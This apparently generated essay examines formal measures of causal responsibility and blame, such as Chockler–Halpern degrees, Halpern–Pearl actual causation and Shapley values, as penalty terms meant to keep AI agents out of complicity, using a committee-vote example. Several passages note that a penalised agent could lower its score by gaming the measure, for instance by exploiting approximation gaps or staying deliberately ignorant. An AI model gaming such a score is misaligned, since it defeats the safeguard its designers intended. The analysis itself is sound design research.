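# Formal measures of responsibility and blame as penalties for complicity

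## What do formal measures of responsibility measure, and why make a penalty of them?

A formal measure of responsibility is a rule for calculating how responsible each agent is for an outcome. It uses a mathematical description of an event, including what would have happened had people acted differently, to give each agent a number, usually between 0 and 1. The best known such measure is the degree of responsibility, which the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004. Researchers who study systems of interacting agents have since used such measures as penalties, subtracting an agent's score from whatever the agent is trying to maximise so that it does worse when it is responsible for something bad. Such a penalty might keep an agent out of other people's wrongdoing, or it might just give the agent a reason to arrange things so that its score is low.

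Suppose a committee of eleven votes by simple majority on an order to divert a village's water supply, which will seriously harm the villagers. How responsible for the harm is a member who voted for the order? If the vote was 6–5, the order would have failed without her. If it was 11–0, she can correctly say that her vote made no difference. But so can each of the other ten, and it would be odd to conclude that nobody passed the order. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses an election with the same two results. On his account, every voter for the winner is a cause of the victory in both cases, but each bears less responsibility when the vote is 11–0 than when it is 6–5.

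### The committee as a causal model

Talk of what "would have" happened needs a model of what depends on what. A structural causal model is a set of variables together with equations that fix how each variable gets its value from the others. Halpern's election takes twelve variables and so does the committee. V1 to V11 stand for the votes, with V1 = 1 if member 1 votes for the order and V1 = 0 if she votes against. H stands for the harm, and its equation is

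H = 1 if V1 + V2 + … + V11 ≥ 6, and H = 0 otherwise.

Factors outside the model, such as party loyalty, a bribe or an honest mistake, determine how the members vote. The model takes the resulting values of V1 to V11 as given.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value. To find out what would have happened had member 1 voted against, we replace the equation for V1 with V1 = 0, leave the other equations unchanged and solve again. If the vote was 11–0, the sum falls to ten and H stays at 1. If it was 6–5, the sum falls to five and H becomes 0. Changing a vote can change H, but changing H doesn't change any vote. If a court strikes down the order, for example, H becomes 0 and the votes stay as they were.

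The modeller chooses the variables, and that choice affects what can count as a cause. Halpern observes that smoking cannot come out as a cause of a patient's lung cancer in a model with no variable for smoking. By the same logic, the committee's chair, who put the order on the agenda, cannot come out as a cause in a model with no variable for the chair. Halpern does not think there is always one right model, and he counts it as a merit that people who disagree about causes end up arguing about which model describes the world better. That seems right for a court, but it is less comfortable if the agent with something to lose from a high score also has a say in the model.

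### When the harm would have happened anyway

An outcome is but-for dependent on an act if it would not have happened had that act been different and everything else run its course. Halpern traces the idea back to Hume and describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. When the vote is 6–5, each of the six votes for the order passes this test.

The but-for test fails in two kinds of case. In overdetermination, more contributors acted than the outcome needed, so no single one was necessary. The 11–0 vote is an example, and so is a forest fire started by a dropped match and a lightning strike together when either would have been enough. In pre-emption, one cause brings about the outcome before a backup cause can. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's smashes it a moment before Billy's would have. The same happens in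 a committee if the chair signs the order on Monday under emergency powers and the members, who would have approved it on Tuesday, cancel their meeting. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a case in which someone stabs Jim and someone poisons him. Without the stabbing he dies of the poison, and without the poison he dies of the stabbing, so neither counts as a cause of his death under the but-for test.

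Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl repaired the test by checking whether the outcome depends on the act once some of the other facts are changed or held fixed. The literature calls such a setting a contingency. An act is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it, either outright or under a suitable contingency. If five of the other ten votes in an 11–0 result are switched, the remaining member's vote decides the outcome, so all eleven votes are actual causes on Halpern and Pearl's original definition. In the bottle example, *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, and the bottle then survives unless Suzy throws.

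The word "suitable" matters because if we could freely imagine that Suzy never threw, Billy's throw would also be a cause, although his rock never touched the bottle. Halpern finds that a model recording only who threw classifies both throws as causes. The model needs extra variables for whose rock hit to distinguish the two throws.

### Causing, being responsible, being to blame, being complicit

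People use "cause", "responsibility" and "blame" loosely, but a penalty on one is not a penalty on the others. An agent either causes an outcome or does not, whereas responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's sense comes in degrees and depends on how far the facts are from a situation in which the agent's act would have been decisive. Their measure is purely causal. The voters in Halpern's example get their scores for electing somebody, and would get the same scores if they had voted to harm somebody. Anyone who builds a penalty from the measure therefore has to decide separately which outcomes count as harms. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use a different formula and also say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, an area in which they see no clear consensus.

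Blame depends on what the agent should have expected. In Halpern's example, a doctor's treatment kills a patient. The doctor may bear full responsibility for the death, but if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, he is perhaps not to blame. Halpern adds that the relevant question may be what the doctor ought to have known, in which case ignorance alone would not excuse him. Responsibility and blame can also be distributed differently across a group. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and none of the ten knows whose. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

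Complicity is wrongdoing by contributing to a wrong whose main author is someone else. In criminal law it covers aiding, abetting or facilitating an offence. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) extends the idea to chatbots and uses the term "complicit facilitation" for answers that help a user do something illegal. In the committee case, the clearest candidate for complicity is the clerk who drafts the order knowing what it will do. He has no vote, and if another clerk would have drafted the order in his place, the harm does not depend on him. Most people would still call him complicit, though philosophers disagree about whether that is because of his causal contribution, his knowledge or his willingness to go along. Neither Chockler and Halpern's measure nor Mu and Najib's takes the main author of a wrong as an input, so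 either could track complicity only indirectly.

### Rules about one's own conduct

People who object to complicity usually think that they should not take part in a wrong, whatever others do. Philosophers call this kind of rule agent-relative. Derek Parfit, who introduced the term, called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*). For example, "Let there be as few harmful orders as possible" gives the whole committee a common aim, while "Do not vote for a harmful order" gives each member a different aim, because each is responsible only for their own vote.

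The two rules conflict when a colleague offers a trade. Suppose that if a member votes for this harmful order, the colleague will vote against two equally harmful orders next month and so defeat them. The agent-neutral rule favours the deal, but it is forbidden by the agent-relative rule, which matches the familiar deontological position described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), that an agent may not make certain wrongful choices even to minimise the number of choices of that kind.

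Complicity only partly fits this picture. The same entry reports that agent-centred theories which focus on actions commonly distinguish causing an evil from enabling or aiding someone else to cause it. On such a view, a man may not kill a policeman to save his own family, but he is not categorically forbidden to drive terrorists to the place where they will kill the policeman. His help still matters morally, but good enough consequences can justify it. If that is right, much of what people call complicity can be weighed against good consequences, and a numerical penalty is at least the right kind of tool for doing so.

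A penalty term puts the price into an agent's objective:

U = reward − λ × score

Mu and Najib define the utility U of their "responsibility-aware" agents as expected payoff minus λ times the agent's own degree of responsibility for a bad outcome. Each agent maximises U, so the penalty weight λ determines how much reward it will give up to avoid a given amount of responsibility. In their running example, two autonomous vehicles approach a junction in snow. Each wants to get through quickly, braking may fail, and if neither brakes they collide.

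Suppose, with made-up numbers, that voting for the order is worth 3 to a committee member because it pleases her allies, that voting against it is worth 0 and carries no score, and that λ is 10. If voting for the order would give her a score of 0.5, the penalty is 5 and she votes against it. If the score would be 0.2, the penalty is 2 and she votes for it. Her vote changes when the score passes 0.3.

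Subtracting the harm itself instead of the score makes no difference at 11–0. H is 1 whichever way she votes, so the penalty is the same either way and her allies' approval decides her vote. Unlike this agent-neutral penalty, a penalty on her own score can give her a reason to refuse even when refusing is futile. That is most of its appeal to anyone who wants an agent that stays out of wrongdoing it cannot prevent.

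### Why a graded score

A flat rule of "never contribute to a harm", used instead of a penalty, would leave an agent hardly able to sell, teach or repair anything. A contributor is anyone whose act is part of what caused the harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. That includes the taxpayers who fund the committee, the firm that lights its meeting room and the driver of the bus that a member took to the vote.

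If the rule is instead "never be the but-for cause of a harm", all six voters in a 6–5 majority for a harmful measure violate it. With a seventh vote or more on their side, nobody violates it, although the original six have done exactly what they did before.

At least one AI developer already handles this problem with a mixture of flat rules and judgments of degree. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's new constitution for its language model Claude, a document of principles used in training, includes hard constraints such as never giving meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks. For most other requests, Anthropic wants the model to weigh its contribution to any harm. Under the constitution, harm the model does directly is generally worse than harm that occurs through a third party's free action, much as a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who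 teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. The model should also consider the counterfactual impact of helping, whether it is the proximate cause of the harm, and how responsible it is (for instance, whether someone deceived it). The document also warns against treating refusal as automatically safe, since unhelpful answers have downsides of their own.

A formal score would do a similar job to this verbal account, but in numbers that a planning or learning algorithm can use. Each of the eleven who vote for the order at 11–0 gets some responsibility, and each of the six who vote for it at 6–5 gets more. An agent can still accept a small share of responsibility for a large benefit.

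### What the score would have to do

To deter an agent from joining in, the penalty has to exceed what the agent gains by doing so, even in large majorities, where each vote matters least. A score above zero for redundant contributors does not guarantee this. In the example with λ = 10, the member had a score of 0.2 and voted for the order anyway.

The penalty also has to stay small for remote contributors, or it will have the same effect as the flat ban. Causal dependence does not guarantee this. If the member would have missed a 6–5 vote without the bus, the harm depends on the driver's work as much as on her vote, and only something like his ignorance of what she was going to do distinguishes his contribution from hers. So a usable penalty probably has to depend on the agent's expectations as well as the causal facts.

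Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility assumes that the facts are settled and known, but the member has to decide before anyone counts the votes. Mu and Najib's measure is also retrospective, and they apply it in advance by scoring combinations of strategies, one for each agent, which requires a model of what everyone else will do. Responsibility can also be hard to compute. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, calls the full calculation intractable for all but very small systems and describes engineers who look only for causes above a threshold.

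Those engineers use the measure to check hardware designs, and this differs from using it as a penalty in a way that probably matters more than the computing time. In Chockler's example, three grants follow one request. The specification requires only that the request eventually gets a grant, so no single grant is necessary, but the measure shows that each still plays a part. A grant signal doesn't respond to its score, whereas an agent that maximises U will lower its score in whichever way requires it to give up the least. The penalty therefore works only if that way is to stop contributing. If a member can lower her score by recruiting a seventh vote, or by leaving the briefing unread, she has no need to vote against the order.

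## How do Chockler and Halpern calculate responsibility and blame?

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, base their measures of responsibility and blame on a yes-or-no test for causation. If an act passes the test, they calculate its degree of responsibility from the number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. To get the degree of blame, they average that score over everything the agent thought possible before acting. Most of the difficulty is in the causal test, where fairly small changes can double or halve a score.

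### The test for an actual cause

Halpern and Pearl first stated the test in 2001, and that version is online as *Causes and Explanations* (2013). M is the causal model, u is the background facts that fix what actually happened, and φ is the outcome. "(M, u) ⊨ φ" means that φ is true in that model given those facts. Square brackets mark an intervention, so [V1 ← 0] means "if we set V1 to 0". For example, when the committee votes 11–0, (M, u) ⊨ [V1 ← 0] H = 1, because the harm still happens if member 1 votes against the order.

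An act X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The act and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: We can split the model's variables into two groups, Z (which contains X) and W, and find a different value x′ for X and some values w′ for W, such that
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ, and
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z] φ for every subset Z′ of the variables in Z other than X, where z stands for their actual values.
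- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC2.

The setting W ← w′ is the contingency. Part (a) applies the but-for test under that contingency, so changing the act must prevent the outcome. Part (b) restores the act under the same contingency and requires the outcome to return, even if we also reset any of the other variables in Z to their actual values. Without (b), we could pick a contingency that removes the real cause and then attribute the outcome to an unrelated act. AC3 rules out causes with unnecessary parts. For example, Suzy's throwing a rock and sneezing is not a cause of the broken bottle, because the throw alone meets AC2.

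When the vote is 11–0, member 1's vote is an actual cause of the harm. To show this, we put V2 to V6 in W and set all five to 0. If she also votes against the order, only five votes for it remain and H = 0, so (a) holds. If she votes for it, there are six and H = 1. V7 to V11 and H already have their actual values, so resetting them changes nothing and (b) holds too.

Under AC1, if the order fails 5–6, no one has caused any harm, so the five members who tried to pass it score zero. A penalty based on the test would therefore not apply to them.

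### Degree of responsibility

If X = x is not a cause of φ, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, the degree is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of variables in W that we have to change from their actual values to satisfy AC2. Variables held at their actual values don't count towards k.

At 11–0, k is 5, because switching only four other votes would leave seven in favor, and the order would still pass without member 1's vote. Each of the eleven therefore scores 1/6. At 6–5, the order already depends on each vote for it, so k is 0 and each of the six scores 1. At 1001–0 in a larger body, each voter scores 1/501. Anyone who votes against the order scores 0, since switching a vote from "against" to "for" can never defeat it. With the penalty weight of 10 and the gain of 3 from the earlier example, a member who knows the result in advance refuses at 6–5, where the penalty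 is 10, and goes along at 11–0, where it is about 1.7.

Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can use the same number to measure fault tolerance. If every component of a system has a score of 1/3, the system survives any two simultaneous failures. This is useful in a circuit but a problem in a committee, because the orders that are hardest to stop are those for which each member has the lowest score.

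The rock-throwing example is harder because it involves pre-emption, and Suzy's score depends on the model. A coarse model has three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = 1 if either of them throws. If BT is set to 0, whether the bottle shatters depends on Suzy's throw. That takes one change, so she scores 1/2. Billy scores 1/2 by the same reasoning, because this model doesn't distinguish Suzy's rock hitting first from both rocks hitting at once.

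The finer model adds SH (Suzy's rock hits) and BH (Billy's rock hits). SH = 1 if Suzy throws, and BH = 1 only if Billy throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. Billy now fails the test and scores 0. Imagining that Suzy doesn't throw satisfies (a), but under (b) we can reset BH to its actual value of 0, and then the bottle survives although Billy throws. For Suzy, we hold BT and BH at their actual values of 1 and 0. If she doesn't throw, nothing hits the bottle. We have changed no other variable, so k is 0 and she scores 1.

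That contingency is a little strange because it requires Billy, a perfect shot, to throw at an intact bottle and miss. Chockler and Halpern discuss a refinement that considers only the settings the modeller lists as "allowable". If Billy's miss is not on the list, we have to suppose instead that he doesn't throw. That is one change, so Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 again. In a later review, Halpern ties this to normality, so that a contingency counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened.

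The modeller's choice of which worlds to allow can change the penalty. Suppose the chair signed the order on Monday, and all eleven members would otherwise have approved it on Tuesday. If the modeller holds fixed the fact that they never voted, the harm depends entirely on the chair's signature, so his degree of responsibility is 1. That seems right, since he did sign it. If the modeller rules out a world in which eleven willing members don't vote, six of them have to change their minds before the signature is decisive, and the chair's responsibility drops to 1/7.

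Halpern calls 1/(k+1) "admittedly a naive definition" and describes several alternatives. The score could instead be 1/2^k, which would give a member 1/32 in an 11–0 vote. It could also depend on how many different changes would make the act decisive. Suppose one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, both may split their votes, and all eleven go to the same candidate. Under 1/(k+1), the larger voter scores 1 and the smaller voter scores 1/2. She would still score 1/2 if she had one vote and he had a thousand. Three of the eight other ways he could have split his eight votes would make her decisive, so counting ways gives her 3/8 instead.

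Chockler and Halpern suggest putting weights on the variables and measuring responsibility as wt(X)/(wt(W) + wt(X)), where W is the lightest set that satisfies AC2. In their example, a porch that can bear 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give each person 1/2, but this looks like a slip. The porch would have held without either load, so each person is decisive and scores 1 on their unweighted definition. The weighted formula also gives each of them 1, because W is empty and weighs nothing. The weights do distinguish the two people if either load alone would have broken the porch, giving scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

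### Degree of blame

Responsibility assumes that everyone knows the facts. For blame, Chockler and Halpern describe the agent's beliefs by a set K of situations that it considers possible before it acts, with a probability Pr for each. A situation is a causal model together with background facts, so the agent can be unsure about how things stand, about how the world works, or about both. The degree of blame for setting X to x is

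db = Σ dr(X = x, φ) × Pr(M, u), summed over the situations (M, u) in K,

where dr is the degree of responsibility that the act would have in that situation once the agent had performed it.

In the firing squad, a marksman considers ten situations, one for each rifle that might hold the live bullet. His shot has responsibility 1 in the situation where his own rifle holds it and 0 in the other nine, so his degree of blame is the probability he gives to the first situation, which is 1/10 if he thinks all ten equally likely. A marksman can therefore have responsibility 1 and blame 0 if he wrongly rules out his own rifle, or responsibility 0 and blame 1 if he is wrongly certain that he has the live bullet.

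Suzy's case is a better test because her responsibility also varies. Before she throws, she considers four situations equally likely:

- Billy has already thrown and the bottle is broken. Her throw causes nothing, so she scores 0.
- Billy throws extra hard and both rocks hit at once. She scores 1/2.
- Billy throws normally and her rock gets there first. She scores 1.
- Billy doesn't throw. She scores 1.

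Her degree of blame is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8. If the modeller rules out the contingency in which Billy inexplicably misses, her responsibility in the third situation and her overall blame both fall to 1/2.

A committee member who has to vote before she knows the result can make the same calculation. Suppose she gives probability p to the other ten splitting 5–5 and probability 1 − p to all ten voting for the order. Her blame for voting for the order is then p + (1 − p)/6. With the same penalty weight and gain as before, she refuses once her blame passes 0.3, which happens when p is above 0.16. So she votes for the order if she is certain that the result will be 11–0, but refuses if she thinks there is a one-in-six chance that her vote will be decisive.

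The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs the calculation uses, and from what time. The doctor who didn't know that his drug was dangerous has degree of blame 0 given his actual beliefs, but a high one given the beliefs he would have had if he had checked. Using beliefs from after the event can also change the result. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from Glenn Shafer, Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield and so raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300, so the spraying costs Glenn $30 in expectation. Once Glenn has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying made the difference, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

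The blame formula uses the agent's beliefs before it acts, since those are the only ones it can use when choosing what to do. Someone who trains an agent by penalising it after each harm might reasonably use beliefs formed after the harm instead, but would then be training it on a different number from the one it can calculate when it acts.

### What the scores leave out

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative acts. They accept that moral questions seem to require both, but they are trying to define something narrower that might help with those questions. They think Truman, for example, was clearly in part responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done and what the consequences would have been, and neither score covers that.

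AC2 represents alternatives only as x′, which can be any other value of X. It doesn't require x′ to have been a realistic option, or account for what the agent would have lost by choosing it. A member who votes for the order at gunpoint therefore gets the same score as one who votes for it to please her allies. A penalty partly corrects for this, because an agent that maximises reward minus λ times its score compares the acts open to it, and the reward reflects what it would lose by refusing.

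Blame depends on an agent's beliefs, which partly stand in for intentions. If a child pokes at the trigger of a gun out of curiosity and kills his father, he has degree of responsibility 1 but may well have degree of blame 0, because he didn't consider it possible that the gun would go off. However, a member who votes for the order hoping the villagers will suffer has the same blame as a colleague who expects the same result and regrets it. Chockler and Halpern say that capturing intention properly would take a more detailed model of motivation and preferences. They also suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their responsibility score, which is probably true for most purposes.

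### The later definitions, and whether the score survives them

The 2004 scores rest on the original version of AC2, which has a known flaw. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, illustrate it with an example from Hopkins and Pearl. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot. C loads and shoots his own gun, and the prisoner dies. Under the original definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death even though B never fired it, because the death would have depended on the loading if B had shot and C hadn't. That contingency changes two variables, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

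Halpern and Pearl's updated definition of 2005 blocks this by requiring that (b) still hold when we apply only part of the contingency. If we stop C from shooting but don't change what B does, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun. A is therefore no longer a cause and scores 0. This difference matters for a complicity penalty, which must give the right result when someone supplies a weapon that nobody uses.

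Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, went further. His reason was that when we say Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, we point to what actually happened. So the modified definition lets us hold other variables at their actual values but never change them. AC2 becomes a single requirement: there is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and a different value x′ such that

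(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

Part (b) is no longer needed, because restoring the act while everything in W keeps its actual value reproduces what happened. Suzy's throw passes the new test if we hold BH at 0. An act that passes the plain but-for test for an outcome is a cause of it under all three definitions.

The definitions disagree about the 11–0 vote. Under the modified definition, no single vote is a cause, because the other ten members all voted for the order and holding their votes fixed never makes the eleventh decisive. But a cause can be a set of acts, and any six votes together are a cause, because if all six had gone the other way, only five votes for the order would have remained. There are 462 such sets, and each member's vote is in 252 of them. Halpern calls each vote "part of a cause" and remarks that what we call causes in ordinary language often correspond to parts of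 causes under this definition. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) adopts his suggestion to count every such part as a cause, which makes all eleven votes causes. Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the two earlier ones.

In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose a system for investigating harms that groups of AI agents cause, and they adopt the modified definition. They conclude that the degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), is "inapplicable" there because k counts variables set to values other than their actual ones, and the modified definition has none. They are right that it has none, so if we apply the 2004 formula literally, k is 0 for every cause. Every cause then scores 1 and everything else scores 0, so the formula no longer gives intermediate degrees. They instead report how many agents' inaction an investigator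 had to hold fixed, and they avoid calling this a degree of responsibility.

The modified definition can still have a graded score. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extend Chockler and Halpern's score to a family of methods and compare degrees of responsibility under several definitions of cause, including the modified one. Their methods consider how many actual causes an agent has a part in, and an agent cannot lower its score by increasing the number of its own actions that would have had to change. For a single event like the committee's vote, a simpler score of 1/(c + f) is enough, where c is the number of acts in the cause, f is the number of facts we hold fixed, and we choose the cause and contingency with the smallest total. At 11–0 the cause has six votes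 and we hold nothing fixed, so each member scores 1/6. At 6–5 each member of the majority scores 1. Suzy scores 1/2, for one throw and one fixed fact.

The 2026 objection is right about the 2004 formula, but wrong if it means that nobody can build a graded score on the modified definition. Under this rule the committee's scores stay the same, but scores in cases of pre-emption change because holding a fact fixed now lowers the score. Suzy gets 1/2 in the finer model, and nobody has to decide which settings are allowable. The chair who signs on Monday also gets 1/2, down from 1 under the 2004 rule. The number that Sardianos and colleagues report leaves out the size of the cause, which contains all the information about an 11–0 vote.

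Holding other people's acts fixed can mislead when those acts were responses. Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee and an assassin who adds poison only because he has seen the bodyguard do so. If the poison is held fixed and the antidote removed, the victim dies, so the bodyguard's act counts as a cause of the victim's survival, even though the victim would have been in no danger without the antidote. They propose two conditions that take better account of how agents decide, and test them in simulations of the card game Goofspiel. In most games with twelve actions, at least two actions broke one of the conditions. Correcting for both conditions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method.

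All of these versions are still in use. Chockler noted Halpern's change in 2016 but kept the earlier definition, because existing work on checking hardware designs relied on it. Two people using different versions may therefore report different degrees of responsibility for the same event.

### How hard the scores are to compute

Checking one contingency is usually easy, since we only have to set the variables, solve the equations and look at the outcome. Finding one that works is harder because the number of candidates grows exponentially. Ten other voters have 1,024 possible combinations of votes, and a hundred have about 10^30. In a simple majority vote, we can avoid this search by counting the surplus votes. The complexity results are about the worst case, in which the model has no such shortcut.

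NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution is quick to check, though nobody knows a fast way to find one in general. A problem is complete for a class if it is as hard as anything in the class. Σ₂ᴾ is one level above NP, and even checking a proposed solution there means ruling out a huge number of possible counterexamples. Part (b) of the original AC2 requires this kind of check because it must hold for every subset Z′. Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed that if every variable has only two values, the subsets don't need to be checked and the problem is in NP.

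Aleksandrowicz and colleagues worked out the updated definition, and Sardianos and colleagues give the classes for the modified one:

| Definition | Is this single act a cause? | Is this set of acts a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | NP-complete with two-valued variables, Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general | Never needed, as causes are always single acts |
| Updated | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

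Problems in the D classes require showing both that one thing exists and that another doesn't. These classes arise for sets because AC3 requires checking that no smaller set would suffice. Halpern's revision makes causation easier to decide, mainly because it drops part (b).

Once we can decide causation, finding the degree of responsibility takes little extra computation. Chockler and Halpern prove that calculating it under the original definition is complete for the class FP^Σ₂ᴾ[log n]. This means that an ordinary fast program could find the score if it could get instant answers to questions in Σ₂ᴾ, and the number of questions it needs would grow only with the logarithm of the number of variables. The program does a binary search, checking whether the score is at least some value and halving the range each time. It would need about four questions for the committee's twelve variables. Blame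 requires a search like this for each situation that the agent considers possible, but the searches are independent and can run in parallel.

In practice people approximate the calculation. Chockler describes an IBM tool that marks the causes of a failure for engineers verifying hardware designs. It makes a single pass over the record of the failure and finds the same causes as the exact method on all but contrived examples. That is fine for debugging, where nobody gains from contriving an example, but an agent whose score is penalized would gain by finding a case in which the approximation misses its contribution.

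## How is responsibility divided when many people contribute or the harm would have happened anyway?

Nobody has to search through contingencies to score the committee, because one short formula covers every majority. Suppose m members vote for the order and it needs q votes to pass. A member's vote is decisive when exactly q − 1 of the others are on her side. At the moment m − 1 of them are, so (m − 1) − (q − 1) = m − q of them have to switch before the result depends on her. Turning a vote against the order into a vote for it only adds to the surplus, so there is no quicker way. Under Chockler and Halpern's rule of 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes, each member who voted for the order scores

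1/(m − q + 1).

On the but-for test she scores 1 if m = q and 0 if m > q.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a fixed total among contributors by averaging what each one adds over every sequence in which they could join. If the m members who voted for the order join one at a time in a random sequence, the order passes when the q-th member joins, so that member adds the whole harm and the others add nothing. Each member is equally likely to be the q-th, so each gets a 1/m share, whatever q is.

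With eleven members and six votes needed, the scores for each member who voted for the order are:

| Result | But-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 (total 6) | 1 (total 6) | 1/6 (total 1) |
| 7–4 | 0 (total 0) | 1/2 (total 3.5) | 1/7 (total 1) |
| 11–0 | 0 (total 0) | 1/6 (total 1.83) | 1/11 (total 1) |

The measures differ mainly in the total responsibility they assign. Under the Shapley value, people's shares never add up to more than the harm itself. Under the degree of responsibility, they add up to six times the harm in a 6–5 vote, where each of the six could have stopped it, and the total falls as the majority grows. In a 1001–0 vote in a larger body, the total is just under twice the harm.

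If voting for the order is worth 3 to a member, as in the earlier example, the penalty weight λ must exceed 3 divided by her score to deter her. Under the degree of responsibility, λ must exceed 3 at 6–5 and 18 at 11–0. Under the Shapley value, it must exceed 18 at 6–5 and 33 at 11–0. Under the but-for score, any weight above 3 deters her at 6–5, but no weight does at 7–4, where her score is zero.

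So the Shapley value is weakest where a refusal would do the most good. At 6–5, any one of the six could save the village by changing her vote, but with λ = 10 the Shapley penalty is only 1.67, so all six go ahead. The degree of responsibility has the opposite pattern. Its steepest drop, from 1 to 1/2, comes with the first surplus vote.

### Blame as a rise in probability

A member usually votes without knowing the count. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame deals with this by averaging her responsibility over the results she thinks possible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, leave causation out of the score and look only at probabilities and costs. Let a be the act the agent chose and a′ an alternative. First they calculate how much likelier the harm is under a:

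δ = max(0, Pr(harm if a) − Pr(harm if a′)).

Then they reduce the result if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

Here c is the expected cost of an act and N is a number larger than any cost. The larger N is, the less the costs matter. An agent's blameworthiness is the highest value the formula gives across the available alternatives.

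The discount is meant for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom by giving up his own life but didn't. His choice raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but most people don't blame him. If the cost assigned to dying is nearly N, his score is close to 0. The discount also lowers the score of the committee member who votes at gunpoint.

A designer who subtracts this score from an agent's reward should probably leave the discount out. The reward already includes what the agent loses by refusing, so the discount counts that loss twice. Suppose the modeller sets N to 10 and treats losing allies' approval as a cost of 3. A member who refuses then loses 3 units of reward, and a member who goes along also has her score cut by 30% for the same cost.

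Harms that would have happened anyway add nothing to the blameworthiness score. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die unless an agent pulls a lever. If he pulls it, five of them still die and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. If he does nothing, his blameworthiness, ignoring costs, is 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five. The score also doesn't depend on whether the harm occurred, so a member who votes for an order that fails 5–6 can still be blameworthy, although her degree of responsibility is 0.

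For a single vote, δ is the probability that the other ten members split 5–5. If a member thinks each of the others will independently vote for the order with probability 1/2, δ is 252/1024, or about 0.25. If she thinks that probability is 0.9, δ is about 0.0015. Her degree of blame on Chockler and Halpern's definition would be about 0.40 and 0.21 in the same two cases, because it also counts outcomes in which her vote is redundant. When the probability is 0.9, the penalty weight needed to deter her is about 14 if the penalty is based on degree of blame and about 2,000 if it is based on blameworthiness.

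Larger groups make this much worse. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he concludes restraint would be pointless and overfishes too. The fish die, and everybody's blameworthiness is close to 0. Even if each fisherman thought every other had a 50% chance of overfishing, the probability that exactly nine of the other 99 would do so, making his choice decisive, is about 3 in 10^18. Replacing his beliefs with more reasonable ones, as a court might do with a drunk driver, doesn't help, because his prediction was correct. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves find it "somewhat disconcerting" that each of N fishermen can score far less than 1/N.

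This result follows because, without the cost discount, an act's blameworthiness is the probability of the harm under that act minus the lowest probability the agent could have achieved. That lowest probability is the same whichever act the agent chooses. Subtracting λ times blameworthiness therefore leads to the same choices as subtracting λ times the probability of the harm, which is the agent-neutral penalty that gave a member no reason to refuse at 11–0. Blameworthiness may be a good account of what we hold against a lone agent, but as a penalty it adds nothing to an ordinary concern for outcomes.

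### Scoring the group first

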